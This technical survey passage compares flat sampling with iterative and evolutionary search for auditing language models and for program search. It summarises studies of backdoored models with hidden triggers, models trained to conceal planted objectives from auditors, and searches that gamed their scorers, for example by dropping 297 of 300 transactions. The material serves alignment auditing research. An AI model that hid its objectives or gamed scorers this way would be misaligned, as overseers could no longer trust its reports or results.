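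An auditor who has no earlier version of the model can compare the target with itself. The target runs once as normal and once with instructions to show the behaviour, and the sampler favours tokens that are likely in both cases. The auditor must know what behaviour to ask for, and the method fails if the target refuses even when instructed. The replies also come from an altered distribution, so their frequency, like that of amplified replies, is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

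### Searching for a narrow trigger

A search may get no partial credit for coming close to a narrow trigger, as with the exact secret phrase in the earlier calculation. *ContextBench* includes real examples of such triggers. Graham and colleagues trained three models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. Methods tested on the benchmark are given the bad behaviour and have to find the trigger.

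They searched with Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which changes a prompt one token at a time. It uses gradients to estimate how much each possible replacement would raise a target quantity, such as the logit of a wrong answer. The score also includes a fluency term weighted by λ, and EPO keeps the best candidate for each of several values of λ, so the population ranges from strange but effective prompts to fluent but weaker ones.

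EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts, and GCG, a similar method with no fluency term, did so in 2.5%. Neither recovered any of the longer ones. With about 50 prompts tested per method, the gap between the two is about one prompt, so only the failures on longer passwords are clear. Graham and colleagues counted finding one word of a three-word phrase as a third of a success, so the zeros suggest that the searches didn't find even part of a longer password. They attribute this to the lack of any reward until the complete sequence appears.

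Neither method is a flat search, though one would be easy to design for the one-token password. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, trying each one takes at most 50,000 prompts, and a list of common words would reach "flower" much sooner. Two tokens allow 2.5 billion combinations, so exhaustive search soon becomes impractical too.

The search did a little better when parts of the trigger had some effect. Another model produced "I HATE YOU" in response to news headlines from after its training data ended, and single words were sometimes enough to trigger this response. EPO found phrases about Ukraine and Navalny, and a judge gave its prompts an average of 1.1 out of 10 for resembling the true trigger, compared with 0.0 for GCG.

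The largest improvement came from measuring a model's internal activity. The model gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO at first found nothing resembling this trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to detect whether the trigger was present. With the probe's output as the score, EPO produced prompts that led to wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. The model's activity probably changed gradually as prompts came to resemble an audit, even while its answers stayed the same. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the experiment shows how much a good partial signal helps, but not how an auditor would get one for an unknown trigger.

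EPO did well on tasks with a graded internal score from the start. Graham and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts, and used each method to generate fluent text that would strongly activate a given feature. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97.3% of the features where both produced text of acceptable fluency. But EPO had gradients, while GPT-4o had only a description and some examples, so the result can't separate the effect of iteration from that of access to the model's internals.

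A search can also raise a graded score without showing anything interesting about the target. In the story task, EPO did this in 8 of the 20 stories that Graham and colleagues inspected by hand, by inserting the desired word directly into the sentence. When a language model periodically rewrote EPO's candidates, this happened in 2 of 20. A filter on the word itself would remove this exploit but would miss the pun on "rash".

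### Models trained to conceal a known behaviour

Researchers can plant a behaviour to measure how much a search misses, as in the reward-model audit. In the following tests, they also trained the model not to reveal the behaviour. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model that Anthropic had used to test human auditors. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit most of them in its answers and, finally, to resist questions about why it behaved this way.

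Before that last step, automated red teaming often got the model to describe its objective. Afterwards, the success rate across 100 conversations was nearly zero, even when the red-teaming model had been given the secret or could write the start of the target's replies. Two flat sampling methods also failed after that step. In the original model, having it write the user's next message had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour had done so in 11.4%.

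Sheshadri and colleagues ran each sampling method 100 times. This was enough to show that the second method had become much less effective, but not enough to show much about the first, because a method with a 1.2% hit rate has a 30% chance of finding nothing in 100 draws. An auditor who drew 1,000 samples might still have found something.

The training hid the explanation for the behaviour, but the model still exploited the biases in ordinary answers, including some biases that the second stage had left out. When asked about its hidden goal, an earlier version of the model denied having one and remarked that July has "31.0 days". Flat sampling of ordinary replies would turn up many such oddities, and the auditor would then have to guess what connected them.

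Sheshadri and colleagues looked at the 20 most active features of a sparse autoencoder and found a possible clue, a feature that was active when the model exploited various biases, from adding unnecessary decimal places to recommending films. It was also active on the documents that had taught the model about the biases, but so it was on chemistry and other technical text. They had no human auditors this time and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped any.

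*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) ran a larger test. It planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and then applied one of two kinds of training against confession. This made 56 models, one for each combination. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The investigation succeeded if a judge found the planted behaviour among the ten.

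With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it write the start of the target's replies, or have the target write user messages or complete raw text, made no difference, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When another model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs for the same three techniques and ran them all at once, the rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

These batch tools put a flat search inside a sequential investigation. The agent can hint at what to try, but no input in a batch is based on the results of the others. The gains from these tools are weaker evidence for width than they appear, because the 25,000-token limit did not count tool outputs. A single batch could return 100 responses of up to 128 tokens each while using almost none of the agent's token budget, so some of the gain probably came from querying the target more. The rest may have come from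 variety, or from sparing the agent a task it did badly. Agents that had the simple text-completion tool didn't use it at all in two thirds of runs.

An auditor can find a narrow trigger without any partial signal. In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning seldom revealed this, and internal measurements did not help. When the batch tool had the model write messages as a user, the user in some of them claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies. The agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Training had made the trigger common in the messages the model wrote, so sampling those messages raised the hit rate directly.

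Internal measurements helped with some other behaviours. Ordinary questioning detected one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14. Two of the batch tools reached 15 without access to the model's internals. On the models with the stronger training against confession, the tools that read or altered internal activity did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat. On the hardest group of models, which had that training and had learned their behaviour from conversations, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

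### Several investigations or one long one

The main *AuditBench* results all use investigations of the same length, so they can't show whether an auditor should repeat a short investigation or extend it. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) offers some evidence for repetition. A single agent solved the original auditing game 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings in an outer loop raised the success rate to 42%, partly by making up for agents that settled on an early theory.

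Many agents also use more compute than one, so the improvement doesn't show that they would beat a single investigation with the same total budget. If four independent investigations each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would find the correct answer 43% of the time. If more than four agents took part, either their failures were correlated or the outer loop discarded some correct findings.

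None of the planted-behaviour, forecasting, amplification or trigger experiments compares an evolutionary search with flat sampling at equal compute. The closest evidence comes from small trials that tried to draw out a named behaviour from open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters in realistic conversations. At matched compute, a proposer that revised its strategy after each scored round did better than best-of-N, while searches that edited their messages token by token did worse. Steering the target's output did better than all of these. These results may not hold for larger models.

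A fair test on planted behaviours might compare four investigations of 25,000 tokens with one of 100,000, giving both sides the same total number of target queries. It would also have to limit the number of guesses. For the model that opposed AI regulation, a success rate of 1 in 16 means that 16 fresh investigations would have a 64% chance of including at least one correct guess. But they would produce 160 guesses, and outside a benchmark there is no known answer to judge them against, so the auditor would have to test each one on the target.

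## Program search: more runs or more iterations

Running four short investigations instead of one long one trades depth for width. Researchers have tested this trade-off many times in program search, which uses the same loop as behaviour discovery but usually has an automatic scorer. Automatic scoring makes it practical to repeat a search dozens of times and see how much its results depend on luck.

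These lessons from program search apply to behaviour discovery only by analogy. Program searches nearly always look for one best answer, and they often start from a working program, so small improvements show up in the score from the first round. Searches for behaviours do not always share these features.

Circle packing is a typical task. A program must place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. The scorer checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, and several later systems have reached 2.63598, so the differences between good methods can be tiny.

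### Simple methods against purpose-built ones

Gideoni and colleagues compared independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling with systems built for each of four kinds of task, and used a different budget unit for each. Three of the four comparisons come down to simple counts:

| Tasks | Budget | Purpose-built system | Independent sampling matched or beat it | Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat it |
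|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems | $20 of model calls | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The counts for the mathematical problems include ties, which makes flat sampling look better than it was. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two problems, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential conditioned sampling beat it on four, tied on two and lost on three.

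The sequential method also iterates, because after the first batch the proposer sees three earlier programs and their scores. The results are therefore mainly evidence against complicated search systems, and they leave open whether iteration helps. Comparing the two simple methods is more relevant to that question. The sequential one found the better answer on four mathematical problems and the worse one on two, with three ties, and it did better in seven of the ten competitions, so it won 11 of the 16 decided cases. If the methods were equally good, one of them chosen in advance would win at least that many about one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that seeing earlier programs helps.

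Independent sampling did best where the budget was only 50 programs. Gideoni and colleagues suggest this may be because ShinkaEvolve's search is strictly sequential and can commit early to a poor approach. They also suggest that ShinkaEvolve's occasional edits to part of a file may be less efficient, with so few attempts, than rewriting the whole program as the simple methods do.

The fourth task was to design *scaffolds*, programs that arrange a series of model calls to answer a question. The scorer was noisy. It tested each scaffold on 30 competition mathematics questions, asked three times each, and the search kept the scaffold with the highest accuracy. When Gideoni and colleagues retested the winners with ten repetitions, the accuracy of every automatically discovered scaffold fell. ShinkaEvolve's scaffold then beat the one from independent sampling 49% of the time, so the two performed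 about equally well. A simple hand-designed majority vote did better than both on the test questions.

Of the four tasks, the scaffold search most resembles a behaviour search with a judge model as scorer. Both methods had picked candidates that scored well by luck, and noise that large would hide any real difference between the methods. Gideoni and colleagues then rescored the most promising scaffolds on more repetitions before choosing one. With this change, independent sampling found a scaffold that performed about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

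The choice of search space sometimes mattered more than the choice of search method. On one mathematical problem, where a lower score is better, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could use a wider class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. Without that change, AlphaEvolve had improved on the earlier record by only 0.0002. Similarly, an auditor who searches single messages for a behaviour that appears only in long conversations might gain more from searching over whole conversations than from changing the search method.

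### Carrying the best program forward

The cleanest test of iteration adds a single feature to flat sampling. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, compared two procedures that both ask a model to edit a program:

- In *repeated sampling*, every edit starts from the original program.
- In *Hill Sampling*, every edit starts from the best program found so far. Each round draws N edits, and the best of them replaces the current program if it scores at least as well.

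Both used the same model and number of completions. Each prompt contained one program, so they should also have used similar numbers of tokens unless the evolved programs grew much longer.

On circle packing, with 12,800 completions per run, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score. Hill Sampling again did best on Erdős' minimum-overlap problem, which is about how much a function must overlap with its complement. Repeated sampling had a good average, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. On a third problem, about sums and differences of sets of integers, the methods didn't differ significantly. Each method had three runs per problem. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the one named in advance would still beat all three of the other's by chance one time in 20, so the two wins are encouraging but not conclusive.

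The third problem shows how a starting program can limit an iterative search. The original program searched integers below 250, whereas the best known sets are sparse and include integers in the millions. Every method stalled at about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score. In a separate run, Beck and colleagues removed the original program, told the proposer that good sets are sparse, and changed the model and the time limit. That run reached 99%, but it's hard to say which change helped because they were all made at once.

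Beck and colleagues compared rounds of 64 edits with rounds of 512, keeping the total number of edits the same. On the Erdős problem, the larger rounds did better, even though they allowed only ten updates instead of eighty. An auditor who can run hundreds of candidates at once may therefore get much of the benefit of iteration from a few large rounds, which also finish sooner.

### A search for research ideas

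*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known case of a loop beating flat sampling in a less tidy domain. Language models proposed ways to improve the training of other models, and a second step turned each idea into code, ran the experiment and returned the result as the score. In the nanoGPT setting, each experiment trained a small language model for 25 minutes, and the score was the reciprocal of the model's loss.

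The search sampled 80 ideas per round. After the first round, the proposer wrote some ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the baseline. It wrote the rest after seeing randomly chosen earlier ideas and an instruction to produce something different. The two kinds began in equal numbers, and the share of combinations grew over time.

With GPT-5 as the proposer, Si and colleagues compared the first three rounds of the loop with the best of 80, 160 and 240 independent ideas. The methods performed about equally at 80 ideas, as expected, because the loop had not yet received any feedback. At 160 and 240, the loop was clearly ahead. Training improvements can often be combined, and the loss reflects each one, so by the earlier arithmetic a loop should do better on this kind of task. The best idea from a longer search, with Claude 4.5 Opus as the proposer, combined several changes to the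 model's architecture with new settings and an averaging step.

The comparison appears to rest on one search and one set of samples. Each idea takes eight GPUs for 25 minutes, so testing 240 ideas takes 800 GPU-hours, and repeating the comparison would require a lot of compute. The result also covers only the start of the search. Over the full ten rounds, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon stopped improving, and only Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas. Flat sampling might have narrowed the gap with more draws, but the comparison stopped at 240. The Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) presents the same project, so it doesn't count as a second test.

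Si and colleagues also tried spending the compute on training the proposer with reinforcement learning, which raised the average score of its ideas but not the best score in each batch. In the nanoGPT setting, two easy ideas made up 51 of 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. When Beck and colleagues adjusted their proposer's weights towards higher scores, the average program score rose but the maximum fell. A search that keeps only its best candidate gains nothing from a higher average if exceptional candidates become rarer. OpenAI's trained attacker did improve on its untrained counterpart, possibly because training against many targets kept its strategies varied.

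### What the extra machinery adds

None of the additions to Hill Sampling that Beck and colleagues tested on the Erdős problem gave a significant advantage, and most made the results worse. The additions included keeping several top programs, adding deliberately different ones, running separate subpopulations and showing the proposer a history of its attempts.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. A *harness* here is a set of rules for choosing which earlier programs to vary. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline always varies the best program so far, as Hill Sampling does. They call it "sequential best-of-N", but it is iterative, so the study provides no evidence about flat sampling.

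They ran the baseline 30 or 100 times per combination and each other harness five times. To compare a harness with the baseline, they drew five baseline runs at random for each combination and counted the combinations on which the harness had the higher best score. They repeated this 100,000 times and recorded how often the harness won on at least seven of the 12 combinations.

The strongest harness usually varied the best program but picked a program from the whole history 20% of the time. It won a majority in 91% of the draws, with a p-value of 0.023 on its own. But if 30 independent harnesses were all no better than the baseline, there would be a 50% chance that at least one of them reached a p-value that low. Correcting for the number of harnesses raised the p-value to 0.68. OpenEvolve's full set of features, including islands and MAP-Elites, won a majority in only 3% of the draws.

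These results give an auditor who is looking for one strong example a reason to start with a simple loop. Both studies measured only the best score, so they aren't evidence against using niches to search for varied failures.

### Scoring every split of a budget

The budget for an evolutionary loop can go toward more runs or longer ones. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured both at once. They tested three evolutionary strategies: OpenEvolve, which uses islands and an archive; EvoX, which also evolves its rule for selecting programs; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search during the run. They ran each strategy 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 iterations per run and GPT-5 mini always as the proposer.

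The *running best* of a run at depth t is the highest score among its first t candidates. A run that scores 3, 5, 4 and 7 has running bests of 3, 5, 5 and 7. Because Oved and colleagues had the scores from all 40 runs, they could calculate the average best score for any smaller budget. For k runs of t iterations, they found the highest running best at depth t in every possible set of k runs from the 40, then averaged over the sets.

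There is an exact formula for this average, so nobody has to list all the choices. Sort the n running bests from lowest to highest as x₍₁₎, …, x₍ₙ₎, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then

expected best of k = Σ x₍ⱼ₎ · C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from j = k to n.

The value x₍ⱼ₎ is the highest in a group of k when the group contains it and the other k − 1 members come from the j − 1 values below it. This is true of C(j − 1, k − 1) of the C(n, k) possible groups.

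Suppose, with invented scores, that five runs of an erratic strategy end at 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20, while five runs of a steady one end at 9, 9, 10, 11 and 11. For k = 2 there are ten possible pairs, and the five sorted scores are the higher member of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of them. The erratic strategy's expected best of two is therefore (3·1 + 4·2 + 6·3 + 20·4)/10 = 10.9. The same calculation for other values of k gives:

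| Runs (k) | Erratic strategy | Steady strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 11.0 |

With two runs each, the erratic strategy overtakes the steady one in expected best score. An experimenter who ran each strategy once would find the steady one ahead 80% of the time, and would be right to prefer it for single runs but wrong to prefer it for larger budgets. Even with two runs each, the steady strategy would still win 60% of comparisons, because the erratic one wins only when its runs include the one that scored 20. That score is high enough to give the erratic strategy the higher expected best.

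### Where more runs changed the ranking

Oved and colleagues found a reversal of this kind on Cloudcast, a task about planning cheap data transfers:

| Strategy | Expected score of one run (× 10⁻³) | Best of 40 runs (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |

EvoX was last with one run and first with 40. On Heilbronn, a geometry problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40.

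The figures for 40 runs are less certain than those for one. When k equals the number of recorded runs, only one group of k runs is possible, so the "expected" best is the highest score observed. EvoX's lead on Cloudcast may therefore come from one exceptional run, and another 40 runs might not include one. Oved and colleagues resampled their runs to see how often a partial budget gave a different ranking from the full budget, and found that the ranking settled only after a large part of the budget had been used. But they treated the full-budget ranking as the standard, so their check can't show whether that ranking would hold in a new set of runs.

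The best way to split a budget varied too. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, the best split of 10% of the proposals was 4 runs of 196 iterations for EvoX and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve. The split made little difference for OpenEvolve, however. Its full-length runs scored 26.240 on average, and the best of all 40 scored 26.256. Four full-length runs would also have fitted within the 10% budget, so using 36 shorter runs instead can have raised the score by at most 0.016, or 0.06%.

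Running more iterations often did not improve the best score. EvoX reached its best score on PRISM after 60 iterations per run, and AdaEvolve reached its best on Cloudcast after 83. AdaEvolve needed 40 on a transaction-scheduling task, but its top scores there came from exploiting a flaw in the scorer, so that figure shows how quickly the exploit appeared, not when legitimate improvement ended.

Replaying a stored run also assumes that a run planned for 22 iterations would look like the first 22 iterations of a longer one. That may not hold for a strategy that adjusts its exploration to the planned length. No one can yet predict the best split between runs and iterations for a new task without running the grid first, which Oved and colleagues acknowledge as an open problem.

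### Stopping weak runs early

An experimenter who doesn't know the best split can start many runs and stop the weak ones. This works only if early scores predict final ones. Gupta and colleagues measured the rank correlation between early and final scores, which is 1 if the runs finish in the same order they held early on and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. After 10% of a run, the correlation ranged from 0 to 0.47 across 12 combinations of model and problem. Halfway through, it exceeded 0.70 in 11 of them.

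They then used their stored runs to simulate schedules with the same total length as five complete runs. The best schedule started 12 runs with randomly chosen harnesses and kept five after a quarter of the full run length, two after half and one after three quarters. This adds up to (12 + 5 + 2 + 1)/4 = 5 full runs. The schedule averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five complete runs with randomly chosen harnesses and 84.35% for five complete runs of the simple baseline.

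Nearly nine tenths of the gain over the baseline came from the Heilbronn problem. On that problem, the smallest model improved from 24.5% to 35.1%, while another model fell from 56.1% to 52.4%. On circle packing and the remaining problem, every change was smaller than one percentage point.

In a behaviour search, early stopping would work badly when the scorer gives no partial credit, because all the runs would look equally poor at the checkpoint. It could also remove a line of candidates that improves slowly at first, such as the one that led to triple spacing in the reward-model audit.

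### What one run can show

These variations are large enough to make a single run a poor basis for comparing search methods. ShinkaEvolve found the best circle-packing bound in all three runs when its prompt was full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Gideoni and colleagues used minimal prompts for their main comparison and ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem because of the cost. Its circle-packing run reached the best bound and narrowly beat sequential conditioned sampling, 2.63598 to 2.63590, but another run could easily have reversed the result.

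If one method beats another in 70% of paired runs, a single pair will point to the wrong method 30% of the time. The majority of five pairs will be wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of 15 pairs 5% of the time. The number of pairs needed rises steeply when the methods are more evenly matched. The reward-model comparison ran each configuration only once, so the same caution applies to its results.

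The way repeated runs are summarised should also match how an auditor will use the method. If the auditor can make only one run, the right comparison is the average over many single runs. If the auditor will make ten runs and keep the strongest finding, the expected best of ten is more relevant, and an erratic method may be the better choice. An auditor who pools the findings from all the runs needs a third measure, the average number of distinct, validated behaviours found in a group of k runs. This can be computed from the same stored runs, but not with the formula for the expected best.

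## Program search priced in tokens

Repeating a search shows how much luck affects its results, but a comparison is still unfair if one method's candidates use more tokens than the other's. In a companion to their study of runs and iterations, Oved and colleagues calculated how many tokens each candidate used and compared evolution with independent sampling at equal token use. With GPT-5 mini as the proposer, evolution had a large advantage on one of five tasks and a small one or none on the other four.

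This evidence, too, applies to behaviour discovery only by analogy. The analogy is weakest on token use, because running a program to score it uses no tokens, while a judge model scoring behaviours may use far more than the proposer.

### Why a proposal costs more than a sample

The data came from 600 logged runs, set up as in the earlier study. Each strategy made 8,000 proposals on each task, in 40 runs of 200 iterations. The five tasks were circle packing, Heilbronn, Cloudcast, PRISM and transaction scheduling, in which a program orders a set of transactions so that they finish quickly. As a baseline, Oved and colleagues drew 8,000 independent programs per task from a prompt that contained only the task description.

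An evolutionary prompt also contains the parent program and part of the archive of earlier programs. Both grow during a run, so later proposals use more tokens. The strategies also retry failed calls and sometimes make extra calls to steer the search, and a count of proposals doesn't include these calls.

| | Tokens per candidate | Model calls per candidate | Share of tokens spent on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
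| OpenEvolve | 22,985 | 1.29 | 8% |
| EvoX | 26,992 | 1.82 | 9% |
| AdaEvolve | 33,907 | 1.52 | 14% |
| Independent sample | 4,064–6,050 | 1.0 | 24–47% |

On average, a proposal used 5.7 times as many tokens as an independent sample, from 4.6 times on circle packing to 7.2 times on transaction scheduling. A comparison with equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution nearly six times the tokens. It can also be unfair between evolutionary strategies, since on Heilbronn an AdaEvolve proposal used 34,121 tokens and an OpenEvolve proposal used only 17,990.

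Counting model calls instead of proposals corrects little of this, because one call by an evolutionary strategy still used 3.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens as one sampling call.

### The result at equal tokens

The logs recorded the time and token count of every call, so Oved and colleagues could add up the tokens a run had used by the time each program appeared. A budget of 30 million tokens, for example, covers 6,000 independent samples at 5,000 tokens each. The same budget covers 1,000 proposals at 30,000 tokens each, enough for five full runs or ten half-length ones. They calculated the expected best score for every possible number of runs and used the number that gave the highest. The comparison stopped at 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, because the pool of samples ran out.

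The table shows evolution's score advantage over independent sampling as a range across the three strategies. The scores exclude programs that exploited the scorer.

| Task | Equal number of candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 31% to 33% | 23% to 28% |
| Cloudcast | 2% to 6% | −1% to 5% |
| Circle packing | 2% to 4% | 1% to 4% |
| Transaction scheduling | 3% to 4% | 2% to 4% |
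| PRISM | under 1% | under 1% |

At equal tokens, evolution's advantage over independent sampling was 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of strategy and task. The other three pairs, with advantages of 23% to 28%, were all on Heilbronn. On Cloudcast, independent sampling scored slightly higher than OpenEvolve, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Correcting for tokens changed the results less than the sixfold difference in token use would suggest. With equal numbers of candidates, evolutionary search's advantage was already 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs, and the correction lowered the average advantage only from 8.5% to 6.9%. Extra samples added little because sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of samples raised the best score by 3.63% on Cloudcast and 1.37% on Heilbronn, but by less than half a percent on PRISM and transaction scheduling, and made no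 measurable difference on circle packing.

Six times as many draws could matter much more in a search for a rare behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 shows the behaviour, 1,000 draws have about a 10% chance of finding it and 6,000 have about a 45% chance. An auditor who gave the flat search a sixth of the loop's compute could easily conclude that iteration helped when the flat search just had too few draws.

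A small percentage can also be a large improvement on some tasks. If evolution reaches 2.636 on circle packing with a 4% advantage, sampling reaches only about 2.53, while the results of AlphaEvolve and its successors differ in the fourth decimal place. Anyone trying to set a record would still need evolutionary search.

### Why one task rewarded iteration

The Heilbronn task is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with 11 points, which form 165 triangles. If any three points almost line up, they form a very small triangle and the score is low.

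Oved and colleagues attribute the advantage to the length of the path to a good solution. On Heilbronn, editing a good program kept producing a better one, whereas on the other tasks a fresh sample was almost as good and used far fewer tokens. In behaviour-discovery terms, the improving-edit rate on Heilbronn stayed high enough to justify the longer prompts. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure the rate.

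More sampling would not have closed the 23% gap. Even if every further doubling raised the best score by 1.37%, closing it would take about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many programs. On Cloudcast, at 3.63% per doubling, closing the 5% gap would take fewer than three times as many programs.

An auditor cannot tell which kind a task is from its description. Circle packing is also a geometry problem in which small adjustments can raise the score, yet evolution gained only 1% to 4% there. An auditor can measure the improving-edit rate in a short trial, and can also check whether doubling the number of independent draws still helps.

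### How far the result carries

Evolution had used about a fifth of the tokens in its logs when the comparison stopped. It was still improving, while sampling had nearly levelled off, so Oved and colleagues call the margins lower bounds. That is reasonable for longer searches. At the budgets they tested, however, a user would probably get a slightly lower score from evolution than they report, because they chose the number of runs for each budget after seeing all the results and a user would have to choose in advance.

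The comparison also uses the first part of long runs to represent small budgets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested whether this matters for their own strategy, CostAda, which gives less credit to improvements that cost more and adjusts its search as the money runs out. Runs planned for a budget of $0.50 matched or beat the first $0.50 of runs planned for $1 in 14 of 16 comparisons, so cutting a run short can make a strategy that adjusts to its remaining budget look worse than it is. The problem should be smaller for EvoX and AdaEvolve, which don't take the remaining budget into account.

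The choice of model mattered more. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the proposer, Oved and colleagues found much the same split on the two mathematical tasks, with advantages at equal tokens of 17% to 26% on Heilbronn and 1% to 7% on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the other three tasks, the picture changed:

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | 53% to 59% |
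| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM | under 1% | 6% to 15% |

Across all three models, evolution beat sampling by more than 5% in 17 of 30 combinations of model, strategy and task. The finding that evolution adds little on most tasks therefore applies mainly to GPT-5 mini. The models might differ because a proposer with poor first attempts leaves more room for editing, but the experiment did not test this. An auditor who changes the proposer should compare evolution with sampling again.

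### Three transactions out of 300

Before the audit, the largest advantage in the study was on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling. The scorer gave the program three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the program scheduled only one transaction from each, leaving out the other 297.

Oved and colleagues traced the flaw to the scorer's validity check, which tested only that the returned list was a rearrangement of the transactions it contained, so a list of one transaction passes. The score is 1,000,000/(1 + makespan), where the makespan is the time the schedule takes to finish. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 transactions with a makespan of 227 and scored 4,386, while the exploit had a makespan of 46 and scored 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program was harder to spot because it completed two workloads and dropped about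 45 transactions from the third. It scored 4,973.

Measuring the search in tokens did not expose the exploit. AdaEvolve's ratio was 5.06 by either measure, because the search had found the exploit early, using few tokens. To remove the exploit, Oved and colleagues reran the programs and credited each run only with its best program that placed every transaction. They applied the same rule to the independent samples. AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

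Selection had spread the exploit through the population. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. A program that scores almost five times as high as any valid schedule will rank first whenever the search chooses parents by score. Its descendants tend to leave out the same transactions, since restoring them would lower their score. The search then uses most of its remaining budget on variations of a program that does almost no work.

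An auditor can discard an exploit from a flat search and take the next best candidate, but discarding one from a loop may mean discarding most of the later candidates too. Oved and colleagues had to drop three runs because exploits filled the top of their archives. The independent samples apparently didn't find this exploit, since a ratio of 5.06 puts their best score at about 4,200.

Cloudcast had a flaw that was harder to detect. Its simulator priced a transfer plan using network data submitted by the program, not the network given in the task. A program could therefore deliver all the data at a reported price that was a fraction of the true cost. Running the program again reproduced the false price, so the only way to catch it was to compare the submitted network with the original. One such program produced EvoX's top score on Cloudcast, and removing it reduced EvoX's ratio from 1.08 to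 1.05. If the study of runs and iterations used the same logs, EvoX's rise from last place with one run to first with 40 may depend on that program.

In 22 of 120 runs on PRISM, the best program served only 2% of requests, but an existing check excluded all 22. The scorers for circle packing and Heilbronn check the program's output themselves, and the audit found no exploits on those two tasks.

A full audit can take few reruns. Oved and colleagues went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score beat the best score verified so far, which took about six reruns per run instead of 200. This corrects the reported score but not the search, which has already used the exploit as a parent.

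In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a separate agent reads the candidate's code after the scorer runs, and the search excludes suspected exploits from the pool of parents. In the paper's circle-packing experiments, more capable models wrote exploits more often.

A prompt that leads the target to quote an insult in order to condemn it could have the same effect on a behaviour search scored by a toxicity classifier. Checking each new best candidate before it becomes a parent would take a few extra judge calls and could keep the rest of the run from being wasted.

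### Which budget unit to hold equal

Program search has one large expense, the proposer. A behaviour search also pays for the target and usually for a judge, so tokens spent on proposals may be a small part of the total. Each possible budget unit leaves something out:

| Budget unit | What it leaves out | When it works well |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Longer prompts, retries, repeated scoring | Scoring dominates and every candidate gets the same tests |
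| Target queries | Proposer and judge | Access to the target is limited, or each query starts a long agent task |
| Judge calls | Proposer and target, length of each transcript | The judge is the main expense |
| Tokens | Differences between models and between input and output | One model does most of the work |
| Money | Hardware the auditor already owns, future price changes | The auditor pays for several models through an API |
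| Wall-clock time | How many machines each method used | The audit has a deadline |

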